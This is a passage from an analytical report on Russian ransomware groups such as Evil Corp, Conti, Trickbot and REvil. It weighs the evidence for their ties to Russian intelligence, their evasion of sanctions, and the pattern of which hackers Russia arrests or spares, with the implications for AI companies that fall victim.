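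Public sources don't describe any state tasks in later years, and the reason is unclear. The services may have stopped giving the gang work once its leaders were famous. Or investigators may have lost sight of the work, because members abandoned their online accounts and restricted their movements after the sanctions. Officers protecting the gang would have been well placed to ask for stolen files, but no public evidence shows that they did.

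### Why the gang kept changing its name

The sanctions did not put anyone in prison, but they made it harder for Evil Corp to collect ransoms under its own name. They generally prohibit Americans from any transaction with the gang, including paying a ransom. The Treasury can fine a company that breaks this rule even if it did not know whom it was paying.

In September 2021 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, updated its advice on ransoms for victims, banks, insurers and the firms that help victims respond to attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *OFAC Issues Updated Guidance on Ransomware Payments*. A bank or insurer might therefore refuse to help a victim that decided to pay. OFAC strongly discouraged payment but described precautions that would count in a company's favour if a case arose, as Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Issues Updated Advisory on Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments*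 (2021) explains.

Britain and Australia imposed their own sanctions in October 2024. Britain froze the assets of 16 people, including Benderskiy, and banned them from travelling. Australia sanctioned Yakubets, Turashev and Ryzhenkov, with criminal penalties for breaches, according to the Australian Government's *Cyber sanctions imposed on Russian citizens for cybercrime* (2024).

The gang responded to the American sanctions by changing its malware:

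| Ransomware | When Evil Corp used it |
|---|---|
| BitPaymer | July 2017 to early 2020 |
| WastedLocker | From May 2020 |
| Hades, Phoenix Locker and PayloadBIN | December 2020 to about March 2021 |
| Macaw | Later in the same series |
| LockBit, rented from another gang | From 2022 |

Evil Corp also gave up Dridex, which investigators knew well, and began getting into networks with SocGholish, malware that hides on hacked websites and poses as a browser update. Sophos judges that the changes were probably meant to keep victims from realising that they were paying Evil Corp. Researchers could still connect Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw because they shared much of their code, but victims with locked computers have little time to investigate such links.

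The sanctions clearly hurt Evil Corp but did not cut off its income. The National Crime Agency's press statement *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) reports that the gang found it harder to collect ransoms and turned from mass attacks to fewer, richer victims. One victim of Phoenix Locker still paid the gang $40 million, the largest ransom on record at the time, after the United States had sanctioned it.

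Renting LockBit was a better disguise than another new name because it was one of the most widely used brands of ransomware, and many unconnected criminals worked under it. Researchers at Mandiant concluded in June 2022 that Evil Corp had started using it to hide its involvement, according to The Star's *Russian hacking gang Evil Corp shifts its extortion strategy after sanctions* (2022). LockBit's administrator, annoyed by this, announced on LockBit's leak site that an affiliate had hacked Mandiant, but the supposed leak was only a denial that LockBit worked with Evil Corp.

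When the police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they identified Ryzhenkov as the affiliate "Beverley", confirming the conclusion Mandiant had reached almost two years earlier. He had made more than 60 versions of the ransomware and demanded at least $100 million from victims, though the police did not say how much he received.

In June 2026 an international police operation took down more than 100 SocGholish servers and cleaned nearly 15,000 hacked websites, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*. *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) linked the network to Evil Corp. But Hackread names its operator as TA569, a group that security companies track separately, so the police disrupted a supplier of Evil Corp and not the gang itself. In November 2026 Yakubets was still under American sanctions, and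 OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still linked him to the FSB.

### A victim may not know whom it is paying

If an AI company had found a LockBit ransom note on its servers in early 2024, it could not have told from the note which of the group's affiliates had broken in. LockBit had 194 of them that February. The intruder might have been someone with no interest in politics, or Ryzhenkov, whose closest partner had a father-in-law from the FSB and had allegedly stolen documents for the service.

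The company could not have measured its legal risk, since a payment to Ryzhenkov might have gone to a sanctioned gang. It would also have struggled to judge who might see its files. Its managers could have been badly wrong if they had concluded from the brand that the attackers were ordinary criminals, or if they had assumed that the FSB was behind the attack.

Paying the ransom would not have ensured that the data was deleted either. LockBit promised to delete a victim's data after payment, but the National Crime Agency examined its systems and found no record of any deletion since 2022. If the criminals keep a copy, an intelligence officer can ask for it months or years later. A company that has lost source code or customer conversations to such a gang should plan as if the gang still has a copy, even if the company pays.

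In May 2024 the United States sanctioned LockBit's administrator. In Sophos's view, this effectively made it illegal for American and British organisations to pay any LockBit affiliate. The sanctions removed some of the legal uncertainty for LockBit's victims, but they also gave affiliates a reason to move to another brand, whose victims would face the same uncertainty.

### How typical Evil Corp is

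Western officials told The Record that the case was exceptional. The National Crime Agency's paper likewise describes the gang's relationship with the state as "far beyond the typical state-criminal relationship of protection, payoffs and racketeering". Its only comparisons are the Yahoo case and Vitaly Kovalev, a senior figure in the Trickbot gang who had a relationship with Russian intelligence.

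The more usual arrangement seems to be payment for protection. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh, 2024) describes a security officer whom Russia imprisoned for taking bribes from cybercriminals, and interprets the prison sentence as the Kremlin's way of preserving its protection racket.

Evil Corp had several advantages that most gangs lack. It lasted more than a decade, its core members were relatives and old friends, and its leader's father-in-law, Benderskiy, had ties to the security services. Few ransomware affiliates will have such a relative. Belan had none, as far as anyone knows, but American prosecutors say the FSB used him anyway.

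The officials' judgement also depends on which gangs they have been able to study. Police in two countries followed Yakubets and his associates for about ten years, but the allegation of tasking still rested on evidence that they would not publish. A gang that operates for 18 months under a rented brand gets much less scrutiny. If a Russian intelligence officer asked one of its members for a particular set of files, the request could easily go unnoticed. Evil Corp is exceptional among the gangs that Western investigators know well, but nobody outside Russia can say with much confidence how many others have done occasional jobs for the state.

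## Conti and Trickbot: what the leaked chats show

The best public source on such occasional jobs is a set of internal chats from Conti, a Russian ransomware group that took an estimated $180 million in 2021. Someone published the chats in early 2022. They include talk of salaries and ransoms, as well as discussions among a few managers about the FSB, the SVR and the GRU.

### How the chats came out

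On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti declared its "full support" for the Russian government and threatened to strike back at anyone who attacked Russia. It soon issued another statement, quoted in Reuters' *Russian ransomware attacks on Ukraine muted by leaks, insurance woes* (2022), in which it denied allying with any government and condemned the war. But on 27 February a Twitter account called ContiLeaks began posting Conti's files.

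The leaker was probably Ukrainian, but accounts differ on how the files got out. KELA, an Israeli company that monitors criminal forums, suspects that a Ukrainian researcher leaked them (*Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data*, 2022). The Record reports in *Inside Conti leaks* that someone hacked the gang's chat server. Nershi and Grossman write in a Stanford University paper, *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (2022), that a Ukrainian member of the gang passed the files to a researcher.

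The first batch held about 60,000 messages. Later batches brought the total to more than 168,000, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic study of Conti's business. Most were sent in private chats between two members. The messages date from June to November 2020 and from late January 2021 to February 2022, with some gaps. The gang had moved much of its technical discussion to another chat system, and the leaker also obtained logs from six of that system's servers.

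A second account, trickleaks, appeared on 4 March and said it had evidence that the FSB cooperated with Trickbot. Over two months it posted about 250,000 messages involving 35 supposed members, along with dossiers that included passport numbers and home addresses, according to Cyjax's *Who is Trickbot* (2022). Some of the messages also appeared in the Conti leak.

The Trickbot malware first stole bank logins and later gave ransomware crews a way into company networks. Sophos' *GOLD ULRICK leaks reveal organizational structure and relationships* found that Trickbot or related malware had usually provided the access for Conti's attacks. Several managers worked on both Trickbot and Conti, under the same boss.

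The chats are very likely genuine. In *Conti Leaks*, the security company Trellix compared the servers mentioned in the chats with its own records and found many that it had already linked to Trickbot, some of them still running. KELA found more than 40 victims in the chats whose names had also appeared on Conti's leak site. These checks don't show whether the gang's members were right about the intelligence services.

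### The boss and his friends

Conti was organised much like a software company. Its boss used the name Stern. Under him, Mango was a general manager, Target ran the daily work and Professor looked after the gang's tools. Mango counted 62 employees in July 2021, mostly junior coders and testers, according to Krebs on Security (2022). KELA puts the number at more than 100 that month. Recruiters often did not tell applicants that the work was illegal. A coder's remark about the FSB may therefore be gossip, but Stern and Professor were senior enough to have had FSB contacts themselves.

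Much of the talk about protection is gossip of this kind. Angelo, a coder and tester, told a colleague that Stern was close to the FSB "or other structures". In another chat, he and a member called Manuel agreed that Stern was the gang's link to someone in the FSB at about the level of a department head. Manuel wondered whether the FSB was controlling Stern. *Trickbot in Light of Trickleaks Data* (2023), by the American investigations company Nisos, found no direct link to the Russian government in the Trickbot chats, but found that several members probably believed they had the government's support.

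One of them was Silver, a senior member. In late 2021, after two alleged Trickbot members appeared in an American court, a worried colleague asked him about the arrests. Silver replied that the Interior Ministry would want a payoff, while the FSB and the SVR were either on the gang's side or neutral. His answer fits the usual pattern of payment for protection and suggests that the gang distinguished between the agencies.

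Nershi and Grossman report that a government insider told Stern that Russian police had reopened a case against the gang at the United States' request. The insider assured him that the police would not investigate seriously, but advised him to lie low for at least ten days. If this is true, an official was protecting the gang, much as Dokuchaev allegedly protected Belan in the Yahoo case.

### The Bellingcat mailbox

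On 9 April 2021 Mango told Professor that he had been offered access to the email of someone at Bellingcat, the investigative group that had identified FSB officers who followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Mango asked whether the gang was really interested in such data, and added, "are we patriots or what?" Professor answered that of course they were. The Intercept (2022) published a translation of the exchange.

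Mango then pasted part of another chat, with a user called Johnyboy77. This user had working passwords for someone at Bellingcat who covered Russia and Ukraine. Mango asked for the correspondence, or at least screenshots. Johnyboy77 said he was downloading files and typed "NAVALNI FSB". Professor asked why they did not simply copy everything.

Analysts have interpreted the words "Navalny FSB" differently. Rapid7 (2022), a security company, concluded within days of the leak that the FSB wanted the files and was involved in some of the gang's funding. John Fokker of Trellix thought "Navalny FSB" was the name of a folder in which the hackers were saving material. He told The Record that there might have been a relationship with the state, but that nobody knew whether the state had guided the hackers. *A show of support for Russia's government exposes data*, by the Brazilian security company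 ISH, suggests that the hackers were probably discussing Bellingcat's article about the FSB officers who had followed Navalny. If so, "FSB" may describe the subject of the files rather than who had asked for them.

The sequence of events also makes it less obvious that the FSB gave an order, because Johnyboy77 already had the passwords when Mango asked Professor whether anyone wanted the data. If Mango had been carrying out an order, he would have had little need to ask. But he may not have known about one, and the leaked private chats have a gap between mid-November 2020 and late January 2021, the period in which Bellingcat published its investigation.

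Two other pieces of evidence point towards the state. The first is a later reminder about Navalny, quoted in ISH, which said the "chief" was waiting for details, though the chief could have been Stern. The second is an anonymous tip to Bellingcat. After the leak, Bellingcat's Christo Grozev wrote that the organisation had been told the year before that a global cybercrime group "acting on an FSB order" had hacked one of its contributors and wanted only material on the Navalny investigation.

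Grozev's account is good evidence of the break-in. It is weaker evidence that there was an order, because the tipster may have been a gang member repeating what others in the gang believed.

It is unclear whether the FSB received anything. Nershi and Grossman write that the FSB requested the hack and that the gang later handed over stolen documents. They also name Stern as the other person in Mango's conversation. The transcript in The Intercept shows Professor instead, and it doesn't include a request from an officer or a handover. On this evidence, the gang got into the mailbox and meant to take its contents, probably for the state.

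### Professor, the SVR and the GRU

Professor also wrote about other intelligence services. According to Recorded Future, he knew that his "paying" contacts at the SVR wanted intelligence on COVID-19. The company could not tell whether he was informing for them, bribing them to avoid arrest, or both.

Recorded Future does not report that Professor delivered any COVID-19 material. The SVR was interested in the subject, and in July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada publicly accused its hackers, known as Cozy Bear, of trying to steal vaccine research. That interest makes the message only slightly more credible, because anyone who followed the news that summer could have learned of it.

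There is even less evidence about the GRU. Recorded Future says that Professor provided a list for the GRU to review. It also says that some researchers think the list named the gang's past victims, from which the GRU could choose new targets, but this is speculation. Such a list would have been valuable because the gang may still have had access to some of those networks. Nothing outside the chats confirms that the GRU saw the list or acted on it.

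One bitcoin payment is weak evidence of a link between Conti and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Bitcoin Battle* (2025), a study of bitcoin transactions, found that a wallet attributed to the GRU sent about $467 to a wallet associated with Conti on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The link to Conti depends on a label in Ransomwhere, a public database of ransom payments. The supposed GRU wallet may not have belonged to a military intelligence officer, since in 2024 it also sent money to an address connected with the hacking of a cryptocurrency exchange, and it dealt with a Turkish gambling site. The payment was also very small compared with the millions Conti asked for.

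### Academi

The gang's July 2020 break-in at Academi, the American military contractor once called Blackwater, is the strongest sign that someone gave it a task. Trellix found that the gang had also infected Academi's parent, Constellis, and several related companies around mid-July.

Stern told his subordinates to look for chats, contracts, personal information, emails and accounts. Much of this would also be useful for extortion, and operators of Maze, another ransomware, were negotiating in one of the victims' networks. But Stern and Professor discussed what they needed from Academi in a conversation that also mentioned Cozy Bear and two "offices". Trellix believes that one of these offices made the request, and that members sometimes did such work as a kind of volunteering.

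The offices may have been branches of the security services. In another chat, Target gave Professor the address of the FSB's St Petersburg headquarters, on Liteyny Avenue, and Trellix thinks this was probably one of the two offices. That is plausible, but Trellix is inferring it from an address. Trellix also cites a message in which Target told a colleague he would get a reward in the Kremlin if they had really encrypted an American bank, but this sounds like a joke.

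Recorded Future could not tell whether the state had ordered the break-in or the gang had acted out of patriotism, but says that the government seems to have received files taken from Academi. If so, this episode reached the fourth of the five steps, further than the others. However, Trellix does not report a delivery, and neither company describes the state using the files.

Outside evidence supports the theft, but not the delivery to Russian intelligence. On 3 August 2020 DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaked documents, released 268 megabytes of files from Constellis without saying who had taken them. The date fits the break-in well. Once the files were public, Russian intelligence could have downloaded them like anyone else.

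Also in July, Target proposed making this work permanent. He wanted a team to read documents stolen from existing victims, use the victims' payments and correspondence to identify the companies and agencies they dealt with, and rank these as possible routes into the American public sector. KELA could not establish whether the gang set up the team.

An AI company that sells to the US government could end up on such a list because a gang robbed one of its contractors.

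### Who Stern and Bentley were

In May 2025 German police named Stern as Vitaly Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, and had him placed on the European Union's most wanted list. *Notorious Conti and Trickbot Ransomware Operators Exposed in Massive Data Leak* (Apostol, 2025) reports that an anonymous leaker known as GangExposed had already identified him. GangExposed also gave a name for Professor, but Apostol reports no police confirmation of that identification. Knowing who Professor was would be more useful, because he appears in all four episodes.

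On 9 February 2023, the American and British governments imposed sanctions on seven men accused of running Trickbot. Krebs on Security reported that the US Treasury said the group was associated with Russian intelligence services, and that this had led it to target American companies and government bodies. Britain's National Crime Agency later claimed that Kovalev himself had a relationship with Russian intelligence.

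As with Evil Corp, the Treasury made the claim about Russian intelligence, while prosecutors concentrated on financial crime. A US Department of Justice indictment describes the Trickbot Group as participants in a criminal scheme to defraud.

The Treasury linked the name Bentley to Kovalev through activity in 2009 and 2010, but Nisos traced the Bentley of the leaked chats to another Russian, Maksim Galochkin, through an email address and a telephone number. Recorded Future lists Bentley as an alias of both men.

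Both identifications of Bentley may be right. Kovalev may have used the name a decade before the leaked chats and Galochkin later, a possibility that Nisos did not rule out. In the chats, Bentley and Stern write to each other, and Manuel, whom Nisos identifies as Bentley, gossips about Stern with Angelo. So if Kovalev was Stern, he was almost certainly not also the Bentley of 2020 and 2021.

In leaked chats from Black Basta, a later ransomware group, a malware developer called Chuck said that Bentley was linked to the FSB. Recorded Future thinks he meant Kovalev, the leader of Trickbot. If he instead meant Galochkin, the technical manager who used the name in 2020, his remark adds nothing to the evidence against Kovalev.

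### Do ransomware gangs follow the election calendar?

Nershi and Grossman also looked for signs of the state's influence in the choice of victims. They combined names from the leak sites of 55 ransomware groups with a security company's list, which gave them 4,194 victims in 102 countries between May 2019 and May 2022. Eight of the groups were in Russia and accounted for 1,910 victims. The other 47 operated elsewhere or had no known origin, so some may also have been Russian.

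The researchers then compared attacks in the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. They counted each country's attacks per day and tested whether the number was higher in the months before a national election. They allowed for differences between countries and for months when attacks were more common everywhere.

| Period before the election | Extra attacks a day, Russia-based groups | Extra attacks a day, other groups |
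|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Two months | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Only the increases for the Russia-based groups are statistically significant. The first figure means roughly one extra attack every four days. The paper describes it as a 26.6 percent increase in the chance of an attack, but the table it comes from counts attacks. In a separate analysis, the chance that a country suffered at least one attack on a given day rose by 7 to 10 percentage points for the Russia-based groups and by 1 to 5 points for the others.

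Nershi told SC Media that the pattern suggested possible political motivations. The paper argues that if gangs attacked more before elections only because victims were more willing to pay, groups outside Russia would also have attacked more then.

That argument is weaker than it looks. In the final month, the other groups' attacks rose by almost as much as the Russians'. The estimate for the other groups is just too imprecise to rule out no increase, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. The contrast is clearer over two and three months, especially in the yes-or-no version of the test.

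The period also included only five elections, none of them in Britain. Canada and Germany voted within a week of each other. Italy's was a presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates vote, so there were no polling stations to disrupt. The United States had one election but accounted for 59 percent of the Russia-based groups' victims. If these groups attacked more American companies in late 2020 for some other reason, the result would look much the same. That autumn, hackers from Conti's circle were preparing a wave of attacks on hospitals. Target expected the attacks to cause panic, which also helps in collecting ransoms.

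Leak sites also leave out some victims. KELA found more than 50 victims in Conti's chats who had never appeared on the gang's leak site, most likely because they had paid. The Stanford data therefore mostly cover companies that refused to pay, and a change in how many victims paid could look like a change in how many were attacked.

The paper's test of possible explanations does not point to a campaign against elections. Attacks on government bodies rose only slightly, and attacks on media, finance, energy and utility companies fell. Most of the increase was in attacks on other kinds of business. The researchers see this as tentative support for a "spillover", in which hackers who work for the state before elections reuse the same tools to make money on the side. But ordinary crime would also lead to attacks on these businesses. If the state was supplying the Russian groups with resources,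 they should also have been able to attack richer companies, but their victims did not have significantly larger assets.

A later version of the research, summarised in Stanford Internet Observatory's *Assessing Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*, found that companies that left Russia or suspended business there after the invasion were more likely to be attacked in the following months. The attacks could have been retaliation, but the attackers would not have needed an order to retaliate. Crystal Blockchain's *The Conti Leaks Part Two* (2022) quotes Conti members who hated the United States and wanted to destroy American businesses.

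The later version also found that attacks fell after the invasion, perhaps because Russia had recruited the gangs for its cyber operations against Ukraine. Reuters reported simpler reasons at the time: the criminal underworld was in disarray, and gangs feared that insurers would not pay.

### An auxiliary or a business that did favours

Accounts differ on how close Conti was to the Russian state. Recorded Future describes gangs like Conti as potential auxiliaries of Russian intelligence that the state shelters because they are useful. Trellix concludes that the gang had a close relationship with the government, or at least acted in its interests. Nershi and Grossman describe the gang's members as independent criminals who occasionally did the government favours in return for safety, and The Intercept found no formal ties.

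The messages support the second reading better. Among the hundreds of thousands of messages, few discuss work for the state, and the gang's managers spent their days on salaries, malware and ransoms. In the Bellingcat case, a manager had to ask whether the gang even wanted the material.

Conti also does not seem to have had a reliable source of money in the government. Its leaders once discussed a payment from an outside "partner" who might support them further, and Nershi and Grossman think this partner could have been part of the state. But in February 2022, three days before the invasion, the gang told its staff that the boss had gone into hiding and that it could not pay everyone's salaries. It asked them to take two or three months off. Days later it withdrew its pledge to the government, which would have been difficult for an organisation under state control.

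The Academi break-in is the best evidence for the first reading, because Stern specified what to collect and someone else seems to have wanted it. Nershi and Grossman do not discuss it, and they describe the logs as beginning in January 2021, six months after the break-in. Their account may therefore understate how close the relationship was in 2020.

The leaked chats also cannot show how often such requests came, because an officer could have telephoned Stern or met him in person. But the jobs that do appear in the chats were favours passed through two or three managers, while the rest of the gang went on working for money.

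For an AI company, a criminal business that does favours for Russian intelligence services is only slightly less worrying than a group that works as their auxiliary. Few members of Conti needed to know an intelligence officer, as long as someone like Mango could take an unusual find to someone like Professor and ask whether anybody wanted it.

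## Whom Russia arrests and whom it leaves alone

Several members of Conti believed that the security services were on their side. Russia sometimes arrests hackers, and looking at whom it arrests is a way to check such beliefs without relying on what criminals told one another. If officials spare hackers who supply intelligence, those hackers should be arrested less often than others.

Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that Russia sacrifices criminals it can do without and shelters those who are useful for intelligence. It had studied how Russia reacted to Operation Endgame, a series of Western police actions that Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced in May 2024. The police seized servers and criminal proceeds, published videos addressed to individual hackers and put several of them on the EU's most wanted list. Recorded Future bases its argument mainly on three cases: REvil,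 Cryptex and the circle around Conti.

### REvil: ransomware suspects convicted of card fraud

On 14 January 2022 the FSB detained 14 alleged members of REvil, the ransomware group behind the attacks on JBS and Kaseya, and seized 426 million roubles, other cash and nearly two dozen expensive cars. TASS's *Russia detains REvil ransomware hackers after notification from US* reported that the FSB acted after a notification from the United States. *Russia arrests, dismantles REvil hacking group at US request* reported the FSB's announcement that the group had "ceased to exist". REvil had already shut down in 2021.

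Krebs on Security (2022) reported at the time that many experts thought Moscow made the REvil arrests to ease tensions over the 100,000 troops it had stationed near Ukraine. DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022) reported that American officials welcomed the arrests and said one of the detainees was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

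Eight of the 14 men eventually stood trial, in two groups:

| Verdict | Defendants | Sentence | Convicted of |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zayets, Malozemov, Khansvyarov and Puzyrevsky | 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 years in a penal colony | Illegal handling of means of payment; the last two also of using and distributing malware |
| June 2025 | Bessonov, Golovachuk, Muromsky and Korotaev | 5 years each, but released at once | Trafficking in stolen card data and using malware |

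The 2024 sentences come from the newspaper *Kommersant*, as reported by Greig in *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) gives the longest sentence as six and a half years, but that is the term prosecutors had requested.

The courts imposed real prison terms, and the four men released in 2025 had already served theirs in detention, according to the St Petersburg courts' press service, cited by Red Hot Cyber. Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony, so their 41 months in detention counted as slightly more than five years. Recorded Future wrongly dates the arrests to 2023 and wrongly says that the men received suspended sentences, which would have spared them prison. These errors matter for its argument. Its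 timeline correctly says "time served" but leaves out the four men sentenced in 2024.

Russian sentences are not always lighter than American ones. An American court gave Yaroslav Vasinsky, a REvil affiliate, 13 years, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. Another gave the creator of the Ransom Cartel ransomware 16 years, according to Antipov (2026), in *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома*. But in October 2026 the ransomware affiliate Artem Stryzhak received 70 months in the United States, according to Greig (2026), in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea*. That is two months less than Puzyrevsky's sentence in Russia.

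Russia was more lenient in its choice of charges. Its courts punished the men mainly for card fraud, and punished nobody for the attacks on JBS or Kaseya. CyberScoop attributes this to the breakdown of cooperation with Washington, after which the charges over attacks on foreign companies went no further. The defence complained that investigators had not even questioned the American cardholders, according to Proteus-Cyber's *The military court refused to accept the challenge*. This complaint is plausible because the cardholders were in a country that had stopped cooperating, although defence lawyers have every reason to find fault with an investigation.

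Another man linked to REvil may be in a Russian prison. In June 2026 Armenia detained a Russian tourist, Aleksandr Ermakov, at the request of the United States. According to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026), his lawyers say the Americans want a namesake with a different patronymic, a sanctioned REvil suspect who is reportedly serving a sentence in Russia.

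### Cryptex: 96 detentions within about a week

In late September 2024, American and Dutch authorities seized web domains and disrupted servers belonging to Sergei Ivanov's laundering businesses, including the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex and the payment system UAPS. The United States also sanctioned Ivanov and charged him with bank fraud and money laundering.

About a week later, on 2 October, Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles major crimes, announced its own case. Its officers had made 148 searches in 14 regions and detained 96 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens Criminal Case Against Cryptex, UAPS Payment System Creators* (2024). The committee said that the services had handled 112 billion roubles (about $1.2 billion) in 2023 and that their main clients were cybercriminals. It seized 1.5 billion roubles, according to The Record's *Russia arrests nearly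 100 with suspected ties to sanctioned crypto exchange*. Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention that December.

Investigators could hardly have prepared 148 searches in a week. Recorded Future infers that they had been watching the business for some time and acted when foreign pressure made tolerating it no longer worthwhile. They may instead have been building an ordinary case and hurried because the American charges had alerted the suspects, who might flee or hide their money. Either way, Russian officials knew about the business before the West acted, but they had chosen to leave it alone only if Recorded Future's explanation is right.

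Recorded Future suggests that Ivanov was expendable because he dealt in money and had no information to offer, but this is doubtful, since a service that launders money for hackers can have records of who received how much and when. An intelligence service could use those records to find or blackmail the hackers. Officers may have had access to them for years, or may have raided the business to get them.

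### Conti's circle: wanted in Germany, free in Russia

In May 2024 German police put Fyodor Andreev on their wanted list as a member of Trickbot. Andreev was the coder known as Angelo, who had gossiped about his boss's friends in the FSB. Russian media reported Andreev's arrest that July. In September Russian authorities also detained a Conti member known as Bio, though it is unclear for how long.

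A year later the Germans named four more men, including Vitaly Kovalev, who is suspected of being Stern, and Mikhail Tsarev, whom they identified as the manager known as Mango. By October 2025 Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. It regards the brief detentions of other members as harassment that left the business intact. The detentions could equally have been attempts to get a bribe, which a senior member had predicted the police would want.

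In June 2024, Armenian police in Yerevan arrested the leader of Black Basta, a ransomware group with several former members of Conti, but he was free three days later. According to Trellix's analysis of chats that leaked in February 2025, the leader, known as Tramp or GG, said that high-ranking officials he contacted had arranged a "green corridor" for him. In January 2026, German police named Oleg Nefedov, a Russian, as the group's leader.

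If his story is true, Russian officials protected him outside Russia, which goes further than ignoring a German warrant. But the only evidence for the officials' role is his word, and a gang leader benefits if his subordinates think he has powerful friends. The chats also don't show what the officials got in return. He may have given them intelligence or money, or he may simply have had personal connections.

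The evidence of political protection for Conti is weaker. Recorded Future repeats an unnamed researcher's claim that a member of the Russian parliament took private flights to Dubai with gang members, and concludes that the politician was probably protecting them. Shared flights show that they knew each other, but not that he did anything for them.

In Ukraine, by contrast, former Conti members risk arrest. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* that Ukrainian police arrested four suspects in November 2026 in an operation with the FBI. The authorities linked the suspects' group to a wider network that included former Conti members.

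### Does usefulness explain who goes free?

Recorded Future's best evidence is the contrast between Cryptex and Conti. Western governments put pressure on Russia over both, but Russia detained almost a hundred people in the Cryptex case and left Conti's leaders alone. Conti's managers had also discussed work for the intelligence services, so Recorded Future has evidence besides the arrest pattern that they were useful to those services.

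Other cases fit less well. Recorded Future expects Russia to arrest launderers and hosting companies and to spare the people who run ransomware operations. But Russia has also arrested accused ransomware hackers, including the REvil defendants and, in November 2024, Mikhail Matveev, known as Wazawaka. The hosting company Aeza provided servers for Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, but Russian police still arrested its chief executive in April 2025 because the company had allegedly hosted a drug market that affected Russians.

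The argument can also become circular. If analysts take a lack of arrests as a sign that a gang is useful, they can't then use its usefulness to explain the lack of arrests. Recorded Future acknowledges that its model does not account for bribery or rivalry between agencies.

Bribery would explain much of the pattern. In January 2025 Russia seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee in a bribery case involving leaders of Infraud, a criminal forum. It had already imprisoned the bribe-taker whom Messieh described. If protection is for sale, wealthy managers like Kovalev can afford it, while coders like Andreev may not be able to. But wealth alone did not protect Ivanov, whose business was also rich, though he may have paid the wrong people or stopped paying.

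The agencies compete, so he may have paid the wrong people. The Investigative Committee, not the FSB, led the raids on Cryptex. This fits the view of Silver, the senior Conti member, that the police were the greater danger. But the FSB arrested the REvil suspects.

The treason case against Ilya Sachkov suggests that an officer's enemies can be in more danger than his criminal contacts. Sachkov founded Group-IB, a cybersecurity company that investigated hackers. A Moscow court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, more than twice the longest sentence in the REvil case. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), the FSB accused him of passing secrets to the FBI, relying on testimony from a former security officer already in prison for a similar crime. Sachkov denied the accusation. The case file is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether he was a spy or the victim of a feud.

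A dispute between two ransomware groups also makes the market look less managed. In April 2025 a member of RansomHub accused its rival DragonForce of attacking its servers, and said that both groups had contacts in the FSB. If he was right, officers were protecting competitors who were sabotaging each other. That would be more likely if individual officers were selling protection separately than if the market were centrally managed.

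Foreign pressure explains the timing of the REvil and Cryptex arrests well, but not why Germany's wanted notices had so little effect on Conti's leaders. Relations between Russia and the West were already very bad when Russia raided Cryptex, so the war in Ukraine alone can't explain why the Cryptex and Conti cases turned out differently.

Poor capacity explains the weak REvil charges better than it explains Kovalev's freedom. German police had published his name, and the Russian officers who searched 148 addresses could presumably have searched his home too.

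Bribery and usefulness together fit these cases better than either does alone, and an officer may want both money and information from the same hacker. The published evidence can't show which matters more. The following kinds of evidence would help:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Usefulness for intelligence | Officers drop a case after a gang hands over data, or arrest its members once it stops doing so |
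| Bribery | Arrests follow missed payments, regardless of what the gang has stolen |
| Rivalry between agencies | One agency repeatedly arrests the paying contacts of another |
| Foreign pressure | Arrests follow Western demands and stop when talks break down |
| Poor capacity | Identified suspects stay free even when they have robbed Russians |

Some of this could come from a hacker who faces trial abroad and decides to talk. One candidate is Vladimir K., a 28-year-old Russian whom German police suspect of being a developer for Qilin, a ransomware group active since 2022. Japanese police detained him in May 2026 while he was on holiday in Osaka, and Japan extradited him to Germany in October, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). But a developer may know no more about his bosses' dealings with officials than Angelo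 did.

### Arrests and prisoner exchanges in 2026

Several of Russia's own arrests in 2026 concerned people accused of harming Russians:

- In August the FSB raided cryptocurrency exchanges in Moscow over an alleged network that defrauded Russians and sent the money to Ukraine. Some of the detainees thought they were working for the FSB, Meduza (2026) reported.
- In October police detained three suspected members of DataSuckers after a break-in at the restaurant chain Dodo Pizza. They traced a 19-year-old who had accidentally exposed his internet address, according to a Russian news outlet cited by Antoniuk (2026), in *Moscow police detain suspected DataSuckers hackers*.
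- In November the Interior Ministry announced action against a group called Vasya Grek, which had sent phishing emails to Russian and foreign companies, according to Vedomosti's *Полиция задержала хакеров из группировки «Вася Грек»* (2026).

These cases are weak evidence of whether Russia protects useful hackers, because it tolerates hackers only if they don't rob Russians, and these ones did. The cases do show that the police can find hackers, or at least careless ones, when they want to.

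Prisoner exchanges are another test of Recorded Future's argument, because Russia has to give something up to get a hacker back. In August 2024 it got back Vladislav Klyushin and Roman Seleznev. Klyushin had made millions by trading on stolen company reports. His company had contracts with the Kremlin, and one of his co-defendants was a GRU officer, so his return fits the argument. Seleznev stole payment card data, and his father sat in parliament, so family connections more likely explain his return.

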